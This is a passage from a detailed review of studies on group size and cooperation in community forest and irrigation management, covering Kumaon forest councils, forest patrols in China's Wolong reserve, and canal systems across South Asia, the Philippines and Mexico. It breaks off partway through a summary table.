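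The mix of village sizes in this calculation is a guess, and the line would be roughly flat if there were far fewer large villages. Still, the calculation suggests that the drop in guarding above 100 households is less steep across Kumaon than it looks in the sample of 28, or that it starts at a larger size. Agrawal and Yadama could have checked this directly by comparing small, medium and large councils in their own data, or by adding the square of group size to the equation for guards.

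The two studies also count households in slightly different ways. The survey's figure is the number of households formally involved in the council. Agrawal and Yadama warn that this can be a poor guide to how many actually use the forest, because many people had left the hills for the plains. A council with 120 households on its list might have had only 80 collecting firewood. Such errors obscure any relationship with size and would make a turning point harder to find.

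### Satellite images and cut branches

Somanathan, Prabhakar and Mehta (2005) later measured the forests themselves, to find out whether councils work at all, not which size works best. They used satellite images and field surveys to compare the density of forests under village councils, state-run forests, and unmanaged village commons. A council might have taken over land that was already better wooded, so the researchers compared forests that were close together and used historical and ecological information to separate the effect of management from the effect of location.

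Council forests did no worse than state forests, and possibly better, at about a tenth of the cost per hectare. Compared with leaving commons unmanaged, council management increased tree crown cover in broadleaved forest but not in pine.

The difference between broadleaved trees and pine matters for the study of group size because villagers care more about the broadleaved trees. Oak and other broadleaved trees provide fodder and firewood, while pine is valued more for its resin. Agrawal and Yadama, who took a larger number of tree species as a sign of oak and other useful trees, also found that councils hired guards for longer where the forest had more species.

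The type of tree may therefore explain part of the contrast between Agrawal's villages. The two smallest, Pokhri and Tangnua, had pine as their only major species, while the two largest, Kotuli and Bhagartola, had both oak and pine. If people protect oak more willingly, the larger villages had an advantage unrelated to their size. Any new comparison of small and large councils would need to match them by forest type.

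*Forests to the People*, by Baland, Bardhan and colleagues, found 20 to 30 percent less lopping in council forests than in state forests in the Indian Himalayas. Lopping means cutting branches off living trees, usually for fodder or firewood. It is a small, frequent offence that a village guard can prevent, and a tree can lose many branches before it disappears from a satellite image. The result makes it more believable that a council's money buys protection, but it doesn't show that medium villages get more protection than large ones.

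Councils that manage their forests well do not necessarily continue to do so. *Declining Instituted Collective Management Practices and Forest Quality in the Central Himalayas* (2007) describes a steady decline in how Kumaon's councils managed their forests, and a loss of both area and quality in forests that had once been dense. The number of councils was growing over the same period. By 2004 the state of Uttaranchal (now Uttarakhand), which includes Kumaon, had 6,777 councils managing 524,100 hectares, or about 77 hectares each.

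A count of councils is thus a poor measure of how many forests are well protected. The decline also limits what one can learn from budgets and guards in the 1990s, because villages that were doing well then may not have continued to. Agrawal and Yadama pointed out that a survey taken at one moment cannot show how a change in population or markets would affect the forest. Such a survey also cannot show the effect of a change in group size. Finding out what happens when a village grows from 70 households to 140, or shrinks from 30 to 20 as families leave for the plains, would require following the same councils for years.

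## Forest patrols in China's Wolong panda reserve

In the Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan, China, groups of 1 to 16 households each looked after one parcel of forest. Yang and colleagues asked 156 households how much time they had spent on patrol in 2007, and used satellite images from 2001 and 2007 to measure the change in forest cover on 151 parcels. Patrol effort per household and the gain in forest cover both peaked in groups of about nine households, fewer than in the smallest Kumaon village.

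### How officials formed the groups

Wolong covers about 200,000 hectares and is home to roughly a tenth of the world's wild giant pandas. About 4,900 people live there, most of them farmers who also collect firewood. In 2001 the reserve joined the Natural Forest Conservation Program, a national scheme that bans logging and pays for monitoring. The central government gave Wolong two million yuan a year under the program, and the reserve's administrative bureau used about half of that to pay local households to patrol.

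The bureau first planned to give every household its own parcel, but marking out and managing so many small plots would have cost too much. Instead, it divided the forest along rivers, ridges and valleys, and gave larger parcels to larger groups of households so that the area per household stayed similar. About 1,100 households received 40,100 hectares. The bureau's own staff patrolled the other 80,400 hectares.

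Each group decided how often to patrol and whether to take turns. The bureau inspected the parcels twice a year, and if it found illegal logging, it cut the payment of every household in the group. The households avoided the cut if they reported the logger, and the bureau paid a cash reward to anyone who reported illegal logging.

By Olson's reasoning, a household that shares firewood with a large group gets back only a small part of what its patrol saves. The shared penalty in Wolong created a different incentive, because each household stood to lose its own payment however many neighbours stood to lose theirs. Households were still tempted to free ride because they knew their neighbours might do the patrolling.

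The bureau assigned households their parcels and partners, so groups of nine cannot have done well because of who chose to join them. If villagers had formed their own groups, keen households might have sought each other out, and groups with a good record might have attracted new members. Group size could then have been a result of success as well as a cause.

The assigned groups still differed in more than size, because the bureau gave the more distant parcels to larger groups and paid those groups slightly more.

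### Days on patrol

Yang and colleagues counted eight hours as one day of patrol, including travel to and from the parcel. The average household patrolled for 5.2 days a year. Of the 156 households, 47 reported no patrolling and 14 were at the researchers' ceiling of 20 days. They chose 20 because the largest payment was about 1,000 yuan and a day's labour cost about 50, so a household that patrolled for longer would have lost money.

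An ordinary regression handles such data badly because so many answers are zero and none can be negative. Yang and colleagues used a Tobit regression, which assumes that each household has an underlying inclination to patrol that can fall below zero or rise above 20 days. Reported days match it between those limits and stay at zero or 20 beyond them.

The regression included group size and its square, along with the household's size, income, education, number of workers, distance from the main road and ties to local leaders. The coefficient on the square was negative, and predicted effort rose with group size to a peak of 9.2 days a year at eight or nine households, then fell. At 50 yuan a day, 9.2 days of labour was worth 460 yuan, a little over half the average payment of 863 yuan.

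Households with a leader in the family or among their close relatives patrolled 54 percent less than others. Yang and colleagues think these households had less need to patrol, because people avoided cutting trees in the parcels of neighbours whose help they might want. The researchers doubt that officials favoured these households, since the bureau hired its inspectors from outside the reserve. But members of the same group might also have hesitated to complain when a well-connected household skipped patrols, and outside inspectors would not have prevented that.

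### Reading the peak from the coefficients

Group size and its square rise together, so a regression has trouble telling their effects apart. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting the average group size first, a step called mean-centring. In the patrol regression the average was 3.95 households. Let *n* be the number of households in a group and *d* = *n* − 3.95. The part of the inclination to patrol that depends on group size is then

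1.331*d* − 0.128*d*²

The first term adds 1.331 for every extra household. The second takes away more and more as *d* grows, at a rate of 2 × 0.128 × *d*. The two rates are equal when

*d* = 1.331/(2 × 0.128) = 5.2

This is the distance above the average, so adding the average back gives a peak at about 9.1 households (5.2 + 3.95). Leaving out the average would wrongly put the peak at about five.

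Centring also changes the meaning of the first coefficient, which is now the slope at the average group size. The slope of 1.331 is the effect of one more household on the inclination to patrol. The effect on actual days is smaller, about 0.77 of a day, because some households patrol zero days or the maximum either way.

In the forest regression, the average group had 5.32 households, and the coefficients were 0.007205 and −0.001056. The same steps put the peak 3.4 households above that average, at about 8.7 households.

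### The gain in forest cover

Yang and colleagues report that forest cover at the peak increased by 15.8 percent. They subtracted the percentage of a parcel under forest in 2001 from the percentage in 2007, so the increase is in percentage points. An average parcel, 64 percent forested in 2001, would have been about 80 percent forested in 2007.

The published coefficients also give the predicted gain at other group sizes, for a parcel that is average in all other respects:

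| Households in the group | Predicted gain in forest cover, 2001–2007 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 14.4 |
| 7 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 15.8 |
| 11 | 15.3 |
| 13 | 13.9 |
| 15 | 11.7 |

Groups of 6 to 11 households all come within one percentage point of the best result, so choosing seven or ten households instead of nine would make almost no difference. Groups of nine do about six points better than single households, a difference equal to half the typical variation between parcels.

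The regression controlled for slope, wetness, altitude, parcel size, distance from houses and the road, and forest cover in 2001. Parcels that already had a lot of forest gained less because they had less room to grow. The regression also accounted for neighbouring parcels' tendency to recover together, since trees spread from one to the next. Without that correction, the analysis would overstate how much independent evidence the 151 parcels provide.

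A straight line fitted to the same parcels showed no significant effect of group size. If the curve is real, the straight line hid it, as Agrawal and Yadama suggested might have happened in their Kumaon survey.

The statistical support for the forest curve is modest. The coefficient on group size is 1.98 times its standard error and the coefficient on its square is 2.2 times, where the usual threshold is 1.96. The position of the peak is also uncertain. Varying the coefficient on group size across its 95 percent range, with the coefficient on the square held fixed, moves the peak from about 5 households to about 12. For patrol days, where both coefficients are more than three times their standard errors, the same calculation gives a range of 6 to 12. These ranges are rough because a proper calculation would let both coefficients vary together.

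Few parcels had large groups, with only one at 15 households and one at 16, so the falling side of the curve depends on few observations. When Yang and colleagues dropped those two parcels, the curve became slightly clearer. It also remained when they left out the parcels with a single household. The curve therefore doesn't depend on the smallest or largest groups, but a significant bend doesn't by itself prove that the outcome falls in the larger groups.

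Yang and colleagues excluded a parcel that had done far worse than their regression predicted. Nine households looked after it, the group size at which they found the peak. They had a good reason to exclude it, because tourism development was converting land there. But they published no results with the parcel included, and their coefficients are so close to the significance threshold that including it could weaken the curve.

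### Does the mechanism produce a curve?

To find out why effort might rise and then fall, Yang and colleagues used answers about 2009 from 113 households, all in groups of at least two. They counted a household as a free rider if it took the payment but reported no patrolling, and 24 percent did so. They counted enforcement within a group as strong if the group punished members who skipped patrols, for example by docking their pay or telling them off. Of the households, 38 percent were in groups with strong enforcement.

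They then fitted a path model, as Agrawal and Yadama had done in Kumaon. Larger groups had more free riding, but they also had stronger enforcement, which reduced it. One interviewee explained the stronger enforcement by saying that if he skipped a patrol in a group of two, one person would complain, but in a group of ten, nine households might. This contradicts the usual claim that people watch each other best in small groups.

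Yang and colleagues report that one more household raised the probability of free riding by 15 percent and strengthened enforcement by 10 percent, and that strong enforcement cut free riding by 52 percent. These figures are the model's raw coefficients (0.146, 0.103 and −0.522). Because free riding and enforcement are yes-or-no outcomes, the coefficients describe shifts on an underlying scale, not changes in probability. For the average household, a shift of 0.146 raises the chance of free riding from 24 percent to about 29 percent, and a shift of 0.103 raises the chance of strong enforcement from 38 percent to about 42 percent. The 52 percent figure is more accurate, since a shift of −0.522 would take free riding from 24 percent to about 11 percent, a cut of roughly half.

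A larger problem with using these results to explain the curve is that they imply free riding rises with each added household. Enforcement offsets only 0.054 (0.103 × 0.522) of the 0.146 effect of size, which leaves a net increase of 0.092 per additional household, whatever the group's size. By this reckoning, free riding climbs from about 12 percent in groups of two to 30 percent in groups of nine and 55 percent in groups of sixteen.

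Yang and colleagues write that the curve could arise if the balance between the two forces shifted as groups grew. That is true, but their path model can't show such a shift because each force in it has a constant strength. The model can explain why effort might fall in large groups, but not why a group of nine would patrol more per household than a group of three. For that to happen, the households that did patrol would have to put in more days as groups grew, and the path model covers only whether a household patrolled at all.

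Another problem is that the Wenchuan earthquake struck the area in 2008, after the patrol survey and the second satellite image but before the answers used in the path model were collected. Farming provided 42 percent of the average household's income in the 2007 sample and 14 percent in the 2009 sample. The second sample left out households with a parcel of their own, but a change that large suggests that life in the reserve had altered. How groups treated shirkers in 2009 may therefore be a poor guide to how they had treated them before.

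The path model did include one idea from the discussion of large villages, which was splitting a group into smaller teams that patrol in turns. Nearly half of the households were in groups that did this, but it had no significant effect on enforcement.

### Distance, pay and other explanations

Distance, rather than group size, could explain part of the rise in patrol days, because larger groups tended to have parcels further from home and travel counts as patrol time. A household that walks three hours to its parcel will report more labour than one that lives beside it, even if both spend an hour in the forest. People who live beside their parcel can also hear a tree being cut while they work in their fields, so some households that reported no patrolling may have guarded their forest quite well.

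The simplest check would be to add distance to the patrol regression. Yang and colleagues left it out because it was correlated with group size, but that correlation is the reason to include it. They instead used distance as an instrument, predicting group size from it and then relating the predicted sizes to patrol days. They did the same with pay, and the peak stayed at about nine in both cases.

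An instrument works only if it affects the outcome solely through group size. Distance affects patrol days directly, through the walk, and so does pay, as the reward for patrolling. A second problem is that the prediction step included the square of group size among the predictors, so group size was in effect helping to predict itself. Yang and colleagues took this step's strong overall fit as a sign that the instruments were powerful, but much of the fit must come from the square.

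They also argue that distance and pay can't explain a curve because each has a linear relationship with patrol days. But a factor with a linear effect can still produce a curve if the factor itself doesn't change linearly with group size. For example, if parcels got steadily further away up to groups of nine and no further after that, walking time would make patrol days rise and then level off.

To look for other explanations, the researchers tested whether income, education, household size and several other factors were correlated with group size, and found nothing significant. The correlation they used detects factors that tend to rise or fall with group size. It could miss a factor that was highest in mid-sized groups, which is the kind that would create a false peak. The regression includes many of these factors, which helps, but it assumes that each has a straight-line effect.

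The forest result is less open to these objections. Forest cover was measured from satellite images, so walking time couldn't inflate it, and the regression allowed for the distance between a parcel and the nearest house, though not for pay. The images were used only to sort land into forest and non-forest, with an accuracy of 80 to 88 percent, though most of the errors were at high altitude, away from the households' parcels. Someone could also remove a few large trees from a dense wood without changing its category.

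The forest result is not directly linked to patrolling. Yang and colleagues interviewed only some of the households in each group, perhaps two out of ten, so they could not add up the patrol days for a parcel and compare them with its trees. They rely instead on the similarity of the two curves. This is reasonable indirect evidence, because the bureau kept the area per household roughly constant, and more patrol days per household should then mean more per hectare. But distance and pay could have influenced both patrolling and the forest.

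### What the state supplied

Agrawal and Goyal argue that small groups do worse because they can't raise a guard's wage. That can't be the reason in Wolong, where a household with its own parcel received a payment and didn't need to hire anyone, so if small groups there really did worse, something else caused it.

The state also kept outsiders away. One main road runs through Wolong, with a timber checkpoint at each end. Before 2001, some checkpoint staff helped outsiders move illegal logs. After the program began, the authorities enforced the forest laws strictly, and the households and officials whom Yang and colleagues interviewed agreed that logging by outsiders had almost disappeared. The patrols mainly guarded against neighbours, whom people could recognise.

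Yang and colleagues accept that this limits how widely their result applies. Wolong is a showcase reserve with unusually generous funds for payments and inspection, and they expect the best group size to differ elsewhere. They suggest this is one reason that groups of up to 16 households were enough to show a peak in Wolong, while other places might need a much wider range of sizes.

In *Effects of payments for ecosystem services on wildlife habitat recovery*, Tuanmu, Viña, Yang and colleagues (2016) estimated how suitable each part of Wolong was for pandas in 2001 and 2007, based on forest cover and bamboo. After adjusting for altitude, distance and other differences, they found that habitat improved about 2.5 times as much where households were paid to patrol as where the government patrolled.

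The advantage appeared only where pay was higher. Households in two townships inside the reserve received about 900 yuan a year. Households in Sanjiang township, whose residents live just outside the reserve, received about half as much and had to walk farther. Habitat in the areas they patrolled improved no more than it did under the government. The comparison can't separate the effect of lower pay from that of longer walks.

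This matters for group size because larger groups in Wolong were also better paid. The differences were much smaller, though. Pay typically varied by about 87 yuan around the average of 863, so pay alone probably doesn't explain a gap of six points in forest cover. Tuanmu and colleagues did not compare groups of different sizes, so their study is not evidence for or against the peak at a group size of nine.

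A better test would give parcels at similar distances and equal pay to groups of different sizes, chosen at random. Yang and colleagues think an experiment is unlikely in Wolong because the reserve is a conservation showcase. A more modest option is to reanalyze the household data that Liu, McConnell and Luo (2013) archived as the *Wolong Household Study*. To repeat the regressions, a researcher would also need the bureau's parcel map and the answers about patrols. The researcher could then add distance and pay to the patrol regression and restore the missing nine-household parcel to the forest regression.

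## Group size in irrigation systems

Farmers who share a canal, like villagers who share a forest, may be tempted to take more than their fair share and leave the upkeep to others. Researchers have studied how the number of farmers affects this in India, Nepal, Mexico, the Philippines and elsewhere. None of the irrigation studies below finds that mid-sized groups do best. Several report that larger groups cooperate less, two found no relation with size, and one found that larger canals were more likely to have a farmers' organisation. The three studies whose equations appear below modelled the effect of size as a straight line, so they could not have found a turning point. Any claim that mid-sized groups of irrigators do best has to come from reading several studies together.

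### Watching water and watching trees

Canal water arrives along one channel and leaves it through gates, whereas people can enter a forest from any side on any day of the year. Farmers have most reason to steal water when their crops need it, and in rice systems demand peaks at planting. Some Philippine farmers stagger the planting, starting with fields near the head of the canal, followed two weeks later by those in the middle and finally by those at the tail. Anyone walking past can see if an owner has flooded a field out of turn.

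A guard costs less when the season is shorter. In Kumaon, hiring one for the four-month minimum cost 800 rupees. At the same monthly wage, irrigators who needed a guard only for six weeks of staggered planting would pay 300 rupees. If each household gained 40 rupees from having a guard, a group of 8 could afford one for the six weeks, compared with the 20 needed for four months.

Irrigators who take turns may not need a guard, because the next user in line has reason to turn up on time and watch. That reason gets stronger as the group grows. Suppose a canal runs day and night and its users divide each week equally. Each household gets the water for 7 hours in a group of 24 and for 2 hours in a group of 84. If a farmer keeps his gate open half an hour too long, the next in line loses 7 percent of his water in the smaller group and 25 percent in the larger. In a forest, all the households share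 the loss, so a stolen load of firewood worth 60 rupees costs each one 2.50 rupees in a village of 24 households and less than a rupee in a village of 84.

Long rotations also waste water. If ten minutes of flow are lost each time the water moves from one field to the next, the 24 households lose 4 hours a week and the 84 lose 14, or about 8 percent of the week's flow.

Ostrom describes a model of water theft that she built with Franz Weissing. In some of its outcomes, monitoring has no effect. Theft stays limited only if whoever catches a thief gets a reward that makes up for the effort of watching. When farmers take turns drawing water, the reward for the next farmer in line is getting his own water. If the monitor is a hired guard or a farmer further along the canal, the group has to provide the reward.

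Irrigators can also shut out a member who doesn't do his share. *What Affects Organization and Collective Action for Managing Resources?* (Meinzen-Dick, Raju and Gulati, 2000) describes some Indian villages where farmers who missed a day of canal cleaning paid a fine of 30 to 60 rupees. If a farmer refused to pay, the group stopped the water to his fields and doubled the fine. Agrawal and Goyal's upper limit on group size depends on exclusion getting harder as the group grows. That assumption is less convincing for canals because irrigators, unlike a forest council, can close a gate.

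These advantages shrink on a canal where farmers don't take turns. Those at the head can open their gates when they like and lose nothing if the tail runs dry. Fujita, Hayami and Kikuchi, in *The Conditions of Collective Action for Local Commons Management*, point out that head-end farmers can save water but gain nothing by it, while the tail-end farmers who would gain can't return the favour. A tail-end farmer whose ditch is empty also can't tell which upstream gate took the water, especially on a longer canal with more gates.

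The Philippine systems have no meters for individual fields. Farmers pay 100 kilograms of unhusked rice per hectare in the wet season and 150 in the dry, however much water they use. In some Chinese reservoir schemes, the operator measures the water where it enters a group's canal, and the members divide the bill in proportion to cultivated area. A farmer with an average plot still pays only 5 percent of the cost of the water he wastes if his group has 20 members, and 1 percent if it has 100.

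Success is also measured differently in irrigation systems than in forests. Villagers who cut too much wood this year have fewer trees next year, but farmers who drain a river-fed canal this season don't reduce the river's flow next season. In *Unequal Irrigators*, Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson (2002) concede that one could question whether surface irrigation is a common-pool resource at all. They argue that it resembles one because each farmer's use leaves less water for the others and because farmers maintain the dams, gates and canals together. Researchers therefore have no equivalent of wood per hectare, and judge irrigators by the state of the canal, the delivery of water, how well farmers keep the rules or the size of the harvest.

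The largest lumpy cost in irrigation is usually building the dam or canal, which comes before anyone needs a guard. A half-finished dam or canal delivers no water, so where farmers build their own, this cost favours groups with enough members, or rich enough members, to complete it. Where the state builds it, as in the Indian and Philippine canal systems described below, small groups don't face that cost.

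### Which group should count?

A village has an obvious boundary, but a canal may water parts of several villages, and one village may draw on several outlets. Some sociologists think the natural unit is the group of farmers whose fields share an outlet. According to the FAO chapter, they reason that only a few farmers then affect one another directly, and each can easily watch the rest. A large group can also be divided along the canal's branches, each of which has its own gate, while a village forest has no such ready-made divisions.

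The political economist Robert Wade disagreed. He studied 31 villages in the south Indian state of Andhra Pradesh for his book *Village Republics* (1988), and found that the working organisations belonged to the village rather than the outlet. According to the FAO chapter, he attributed this partly to existing social ties and partly to economies of scale from managing water and grazing together. A village that needs guards to keep cattle off the crops can use the same council and funds to look after its water. The lumpy cost is then spread over everything the village manages, so the smallest workable group could be smaller than a study of water alone would suggest.

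Wade explains why some villages organised and others did not mainly by their need for water. Farmers with plenty of water have no reason to organise, and water runs short towards the tail of a canal, so a village's position matters. This complicates any study of group size. If large villages happen to lie near the head of a canal, they may look badly organised only because they have plenty of water.

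### Small groups in Tamil Nadu and Kerala

The economist Pranab Bardhan (2000), in *Irrigation and Cooperation*, compared 48 irrigation communities in Tamil Nadu, each in a different village. Half drew water from large canal systems and half from tanks, which are reservoirs that store rainwater behind an earth bank. The average community had 53 households with about a third of a hectare each. Bardhan measured how well farmers maintained the smaller channels, how often a group of them broke the rules for sharing water, and whether the village had conflicts over it.

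Cooperation was better in smaller groups, according to *Water Community* (2000), a chapter based on a survey in the same state. It was also better where guards watched the water, where farmers came from similar backgrounds, and where the village was in dispute with other villages over water. Cooperation was worse where landholding was unequal or the village had close links to towns.

In Tamil Nadu, both guards and small group size went with better cooperation, which complicates the comparison with Kumaon. In Agrawal and Goyal's model, the advantage of a larger group is that it can pay a guard. When an equation includes both group size and guards, the estimate for guards captures that advantage, and the estimate for size mostly reflects the drawbacks of larger groups. In Agrawal and Yadama's Kumaon survey, the extra guarding in larger groups nearly offset the other, harmful effects of size.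 A similar calculation for Tamil Nadu might reduce or remove the disadvantage of larger groups.

Durga, Chandran and Kumar (2018) studied still smaller groups in *Canal Irrigation and Collective Action*. They chose 40 water users' associations on one canal project in Kerala, 20 that functioned and 20 that did not, and interviewed 273 households. The functioning associations had 22 to 79 members, averaging 48. Households in larger associations were less likely to help maintain the canal, by 0.001 on the researchers' scale for each extra member. The difference in participation between the smallest and largest functioning associations would be six percentage points at most. Farm revenue, however, rose by about 168 rupees per hectare for each extra member.

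Neither number is strong evidence about the effect of group size. Durga and colleagues entered the size of every non-functioning association as zero, and those associations account for 131 of the 273 households. Their equations therefore mix the comparison between large and small groups with the comparison between working and collapsed ones. The functioning groups also received seeds and fertiliser from the government, which could have raised farm revenue whatever their size.

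Durga and colleagues attribute the lower participation in larger associations to their more mixed membership. They cite Balasubramanian and Selvaraj's 2003 study of irrigation tanks in South India, which also linked larger groups with less collective action. If this explanation is right, the number of members matters less than how much they differ, and a large group of similar farmers might cooperate well.

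### Large canals in Rajasthan and Karnataka

Meinzen-Dick and colleagues studied 48 sites on four large government canal systems, two in Rajasthan and two in Karnataka. A typical site was a minor, a branch canal that waters several hundred hectares. In each system, they picked nine sites at random and added three where officials or a charity had already helped farmers to organise.

The measure of size matters a great deal here, because the averages for hectares, households and villages rank the four systems differently:

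| Canal system | Hectares per site | Households | Villages or hamlets | Sites with an organisation (of 12) | Sites where farmers jointly maintain the minor (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chambal, Rajasthan | 305 | 120 | 2.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Indira Gandhi, Rajasthan | 1,300 | 30 | 7.1 | 4 | 7 |
| Krishna Raja Sagar, Karnataka | 329 | 306 | 3.1 | 5 | 10 |
| Upper Krishna, Karnataka | 296 | 175 | 2.1 | 4 | 8 |

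The Indira Gandhi sites had by far the most land and the fewest households. The figures work out to 43 hectares per household, an implausible amount for a family of settlers. The land figure probably covers a whole branch canal, while the household count covers only the one or two watercourses that the researchers sampled on it.

Meinzen-Dick and colleagues used a site's area in hectares to explain whether it had an organisation. The coefficient was 0.0031 per hectare, with a standard error of 0.0015. Another 100 hectares raised the odds of having an organisation by 36 percent, although the data are consistent with anything from 2 to 83 percent. A site with the sample's average chance of one in three would see it rise to about two in five.

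This is the only irrigation result here in which size clearly helps, and it reflects the behaviour of officials more than that of farmers. Only 4 of the 36 randomly chosen sites had an organisation. The other 12 were at sites that the researchers had added because an organisation already existed there. Meinzen-Dick and colleagues suggest that small canals attract less attention from the government agency that organises farmers.

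For maintenance, the measure of group size was the number of villages on the minor canal. Each extra village cut the odds that farmers jointly maintained the canal by about a third, which would lower the chance from the average of 60 percent to about 51 percent. The estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Farmers at sites that were more likely to have an organisation were also more likely to do the maintenance.

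Larger canals had more land, which made joint maintenance more likely by raising the chance of an organisation, but also more villages, which made it less likely. As a rough calculation, suppose a minor gains one village and 155 hectares, about the area per village at the average site. The extra land raises the chance of an organisation from 33 to 45 percent. With both changes, the chance of joint maintenance falls only from 60 to about 57 percent, assuming the researchers' prediction of an organisation entered the equation as a probability.

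The number of villages made no significant difference to lobbying, however. Farmers at 36 of the 48 sites went together to officials to ask for water or repairs. A few people can deliver a petition that, if successful, benefits everyone on the canal, whereas cleaning a canal takes everyone's labour.

Meinzen-Dick and colleagues recommend starting with fairly large canals, but add that there may be an upper limit on size, which they could not have detected with linear equations.

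### Land and people in the Philippines

In 1998, Fujita and colleagues interviewed leaders of 46 irrigators' associations and staff of the national irrigation agency. The associations belonged to 25 river-fed systems in six provinces, and each usually covered one branch canal. They averaged 374 farm households and 494 hectares.

The researchers recorded whether each association collectively cleaned the canals, coordinated planting dates, rotated water, and monitored whether farmers kept to the planting dates or the rotation. Thirteen associations did all four and nine did none. The researchers combined the answers into one score with an average of zero. Associations above zero averaged 1.1 and those below it averaged −1.8.

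In the main equations, which cover the 42 associations with complete data, the score fell by 0.086 for each extra 100 hectares and by 0.12 for each extra 100 households. The effect of land is statistically significant. The effect of households has a *t* value of 1.79, which Fujita and colleagues count as significant at 5 percent, although it is not significant at that level in the usual two-sided test.

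Both effects are small compared with the 2.9-point gap between active and inactive associations. The inactive ones had 187 more hectares on average, which accounts for 0.16 points of the gap. The two groups had almost the same number of households, averaging 371 in active associations and 379 in inactive ones. Water supply mattered far more, as associations where water was plentiful everywhere scored 2.58 points lower than those where it was very short everywhere. An extra 3,000 hectares would lower the score by the same amount.

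The household result is hard to interpret because the same equation includes the number of farm households per hectare. Each extra household per hectare raises the score by 0.59. With that density held fixed, an association can gain households only by gaining land. The −0.12 is therefore the estimated change in score for 100 more households and a proportional increase in land, so it can't separate the effect of more people from the effect of a longer canal.

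Suppose instead that 100 more households farm the same land. For an association with the average 494 hectares, density rises by 0.20 households per hectare, which adds 0.12 to the score and offsets the 0.12 lost from having more households. The score would rise by about 0.12 on 250 hectares and fall by about 0.06 on 1,000 hectares. So the Philippine data suggest that farmers find it harder to organise over a large area, but provide little evidence that large numbers of people living close together make it harder.

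The estimate for households also varies a lot with the choice of equation:

| Equation | Associations | Effect of 100 more households on the score | *t* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for help from the irrigation agency | 42 | −0.12 | 1.79 |
| Leaving that help out | 42 | −0.03 | 0.39 |
| Only associations without special help | 32 | −0.22 | 2.93 |

The agency helped some associations with extra incentives, such as contracts for public works, or with an unusually capable local official. The effect of size is strongest among associations that had neither. This may be because good officials helped some large associations overcome the drawbacks of size, or because the agency chose to help large associations that were already doing well. Fujita and colleagues warn that the agency often gave the extra incentives as a reward for collecting fees.

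They also analysed the four activities separately, measuring size in hectares. Water rotation declined most clearly with size, with a *t* value of 1.77. With rotation, a larger group has more handovers to arrange and more water to lose between fields. The other three activities showed no significant effect. Agrawal and Goyal expected size to matter most for monitoring, but organised monitoring had a *t* value of only 0.54 and was about as common in associations of any size, allowing for the other factors.

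Eduardo Araral's *What Explains Collective Action in the Commons?* (2009) also uses evidence from the Philippines. Durga and colleagues cite it to support the view that collective action gets harder as groups grow.

### Nepal, Mexico and a comparison of case studies

Wai Fung Lam's 1998 book on Nepal covers some of the largest groups. According to Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson, he analysed 127 systems. Farmers ran 104 of them, and a government department ran the rest. The systems averaged 585 users and 399 hectares. Lam judged them by their physical condition, water delivery and the productivity of the land. He found no significant relation between these measures and either the number of users or the irrigated area.

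Another of his results may help explain why. Systems with modern headworks, the permanent structures that divert water from a river, did worse on all three measures. Lam thinks headworks strengthen the bargaining position of farmers at the head of the canal. Where farmers must rebuild a dam of stones and branches after every flood, those at the head need the labour of those at the tail, so extra members are useful. A concrete dam removes much of that need. The value of a large group may therefore depend on how much shared work the system requires.

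The economist Jeff Dayton-Johnson studied 54 farmer-run systems in the Mexican state of Guanajuato, all fed by reservoirs. They averaged 123 households and 449 hectares. He recorded how well the farmers kept up the canal banks, repaired the intakes to fields, and controlled leaks. His finding most relevant to group size is that systems whose members came from more *ejidos*, the communities that Mexico's land reform created, were consistently worse maintained.

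This agrees with the Indian result for villages but not with the Philippine result, which found no significant effect from the number of villages. Social pressure works best among people who also meet outside the irrigation system, so it is weaker when a canal serves more than one village. An association of 100 households from one village may therefore be easier to run than one of 60 households from three.

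Shui Yan Tang coded existing case studies of 47 irrigation systems in 15 countries, 29 of them run by farmers. The farmer-run systems had between 7 and 300 users, and among them Tang found no statistical relation between size and performance. The FAO chapter cites his book for the claim that successful systems usually operate in fairly small communities. This doesn't mean that small systems succeed more often, because most of the farmer-run systems he studied were small.

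Like samples of existing forest councils, case studies also leave out most of the failures, which can make size seem harmless. When a farmer-run canal collapses, there is soon no organisation for a researcher to visit. Meinzen-Dick and colleagues give the example of Mohini, a water cooperative in Gujarat that has attracted thousands of visitors and many articles. About 25 similar associations started in the same area, but only three ever functioned.

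Income differences between members were more clearly related to performance in Tang's data. Of the systems where incomes varied little, 89 percent kept their rules and canals in good order, compared with 75 percent where incomes varied moderately and 17 percent where they varied a lot. These figures come from only 27 systems, and Tang warned against reading too much into them.

### Groups whose size someone else decided

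In most of these studies, farmers or officials chose the group's size for reasons that could also affect how well the group worked. Two studies in South Asia avoid this problem, although one is about drinking water.

Cocciolo, Habib and Tompsett (2019), in a working paper also called *Group Size and Collective Action*, studied villages in Bangladesh that had to cooperate to get safe drinking water. They combined a randomised experiment with Maimonides' rule, which economists use where a fixed limit on group size forces larger groups to split. If the limit were 100 households, a community of 99 would stay whole and one of 101 would become two groups of about 50, so two nearly identical communities would end up with groups of very different sizes.

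In Bangladesh, larger groups put in less effort per person but were somewhat more successful overall at installing safe water sources, as Chamberlin's theory would suggest. This pattern fits a good that one group provides once and everyone then uses. Irrigators also divide water among themselves every week, and the Bangladeshi result doesn't show how group size affects that division.

*Modes of Collective Action in Village Economies* deals with farming communities in Sri Lanka, where a government lottery had assigned most of the farmers to their communities, so households ended up in large or small communities largely by chance. Self-interested households without land tended to free ride. Free riding was less of a problem for work directly related to production, and for contributions of money than for other contributions. Cleaning a canal is directly related to production, which discourages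 free riding, but it usually requires labour rather than money, which encourages it. These differences may partly explain why studies that measure different activities disagree about the effect of group size.

### Do the studies add up to a curve?

Irrigation researchers have often looked for curved relationships, but mostly with factors other than group size. Meinzen-Dick and colleagues expected farmers to cooperate most where water was moderately scarce, but found no such pattern in where organisations formed. In the Philippines, farmers cooperated less where water was plentiful, but no less under severe shortage than under moderate shortage. Bardhan found that conflict over water was most common at intermediate levels of land inequality. In the Chinese schemes that measure water at the canal intake, groups were most likely to appoint a manager when the price of water was intermediate,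 although the evidence was weak in the full sample. The number of plots in the group had no significant effect.

Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson suggested in 2002 that someone review the effects of group size, as they had done for inequality. They cited the study of 28 forest councils in Kumaon as an example of work on group size, but cited no irrigation study with a similar result.

The irrigation studies can still be lined up by the size of their groups:

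| Study | Average number of users | Outcome | Result for larger groups | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durga and colleagues, Kerala | 48 | Taking part in canal maintenance | Slightly lower | Not tested |
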